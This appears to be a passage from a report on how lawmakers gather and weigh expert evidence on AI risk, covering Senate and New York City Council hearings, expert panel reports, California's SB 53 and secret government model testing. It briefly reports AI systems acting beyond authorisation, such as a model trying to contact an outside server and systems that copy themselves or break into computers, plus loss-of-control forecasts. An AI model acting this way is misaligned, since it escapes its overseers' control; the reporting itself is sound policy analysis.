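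Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. He suggested strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company pays for the harm even if nobody intended it or acted carelessly. Senators could assess his main argument from existing law, without confidential facts.

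Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His evidence came from the people who have to defend against such attacks, and it suggested a simple precaution that doesn't require understanding the model.

### Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

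The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years, AI models might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He relied on research Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts, and Russell and Bengio lacked comparable access to check it.

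Russell and Bengio gave lawmakers a broader understanding of how AI systems work and how regulation might apply to them. Bengio warned that human-level AI could come much sooner than he had once expected. Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Three years later, House members proposed a kill-switch bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Russell had identified the danger without inside information, but the bill seems to have been prompted by the incident OpenAI disclosed rather than by his testimony.

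Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, was due to brief senators privately on 16 September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that he would appear for an hour with the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had read OpenAI's transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, so she could supply recent evidence that Hinton lacked. Because the session was private, outsiders can't tell how the speakers separated evidence from opinion.

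A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal AI agency (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Semafor had reported a week before the briefing that Sanders was already planning a bill, so the experts didn't give him the idea, though they may have won over other senators.

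### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council used stronger powers than Hawley had used with Altman. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend its hearing on 5 October only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). They and Meta testified under oath. SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

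Putting witnesses under oath discourages lying but doesn't ensure that they can answer lawmakers' questions. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, who tests models for dangers, while the other three companies sent policy staff. When council members asked OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer about the company's dismissal of safety researchers, she said she had not been involved and didn't know whether they had been fired for sharing information. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the hearing was due to include dozens of speakers on 14 panels, which left little time to follow up on unanswered questions.

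The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the risk in a worst-case catastrophe. None could, which understandably frustrated her. No company has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A statistician could have suggested questions with measurable answers, such as how often a company's monitors miss a staged attack or how many incidents the company finds per million agent runs.

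The outside witnesses who attracted the most attention were former employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said that on its current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave related warnings. Their experience helps lawmakers understand how companies make decisions, but it doesn't establish that their forecasts about humanity's future are correct.

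### What academics can judge from outside

Academics are especially useful when the evidence is public but hard to interpret. A survey researcher could explain to lawmakers what was wrong with Anthropic's staff survey, and the Princeton team could explain how much its two rejected papers show about AI research. Academics can also compare AI with fields that lawmakers know better, as Ohm did with liability law.

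Experts who advise lawmakers are limited by what company documents disclose. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three recent incidents at Level 2 on the institute's own scale for loss of control. A shared scale helps lawmakers compare cases, but an analyst who applies it correctly can still give the wrong rating if a company leaves out a serious detail.

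Lawmakers face the same problem when they cite incidents themselves. In a November letter to the White House's AI task force, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds mentioned a Chinese-developed Qwen model that had tried to contact a server in China without authorisation (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026)). The report came from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that competes with Chinese models. Cohere may be right, but an independent laboratory should try to reproduce this kind of claim.

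### Two reports by expert panels

An expert panel can weigh hundreds of studies, far more than a witness can cover in five minutes of testimony. More than 100 experts led by Bengio produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They reviewed existing evidence from academic papers, government research and company documents, and did not test models themselves.

The experts used company disclosures but warned about their limits. For example, they reported that developers had added safeguards to some models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These decisions were public, but the experts could not rerun the tests behind them. They also warned that pre-release test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in use.

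Legislators can use the panel's report as a common set of facts, but its influence on law is hard to trace because the panel deliberately made no specific policy recommendations. The report came out before Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack.

California's expert report had a much clearer effect. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. A group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report combined AI research with lessons from other fields, including the tobacco industry, where companies had hidden evidence of harm.

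The group took companies' own warnings seriously, citing developers' reports of rapid gains in dangerous abilities as evidence that the risks had grown since its March draft. This makes sense because a company has less reason to invent a danger than to hide one, although it may also want its product to seem powerful. The group wanted outside checks on reassuring claims and recommended third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators.

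Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, and the legislature mentioned the group's work in the law's findings. The law reflects much of the group's advice on disclosure, including publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. But it only requires companies to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, not to use any, so it omits the part of the group's advice that would most directly have tested companies' disclosures.

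### When experts disagree

Some apparent disagreements between experts are about which number matters. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* collects the reactions. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, joked that AI had hit a wall because people could no longer measure it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, objected that the measurement problem would disappear if METR demanded 95% reliability. At 80% reliability, the model's time horizon was under four hours.

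Either figure could help a lawmaker, depending on the danger. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But a hospital that lets an agent work unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to reconcile. Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Coxon thought losing control was "more likely than not" and could end in extinction. These forecasts concern different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the experts disagree. Lawmakers should ask each forecaster what event they are predicting, by when, and what evidence would change their estimate. Hawley's liability proposal didn't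 depend on an estimate of extinction risk, and he took no position on that risk.

### Secret government tests

Government testing could give lawmakers evidence that doesn't depend on companies' accounts, but in the United States much of it is secret. In August 2026, the White House decided not to publish its updated framework for voluntary pre-release tests of frontier models. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) explains that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered, the "trusted partners" or the results. Outside researchers therefore can't judge whether a favourable decision reflects a good test, a weak one or political favour.

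Londoño accepts that officials must hide details that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. That distinction is sensible, but he goes too far in calling such a framework worse than none. A secret test can still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, even though it can't give the public much reason for confidence.

Secrecy limits Congress too. Members can receive classified briefings, but they can't repeat the contents at a public hearing or ask an outside academic who lacks clearance to check the method. Even Sen. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, joined four other Democrats in a letter pressing the administration about what his office called its "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

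Cantwell wants federal agencies, including the national laboratories, to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. That would reduce lawmakers' dependence on companies, but only if the agencies publish enough for others to judge their work. The tests of GPT-6 Astra by Britain's AISI show that a government body can do this.
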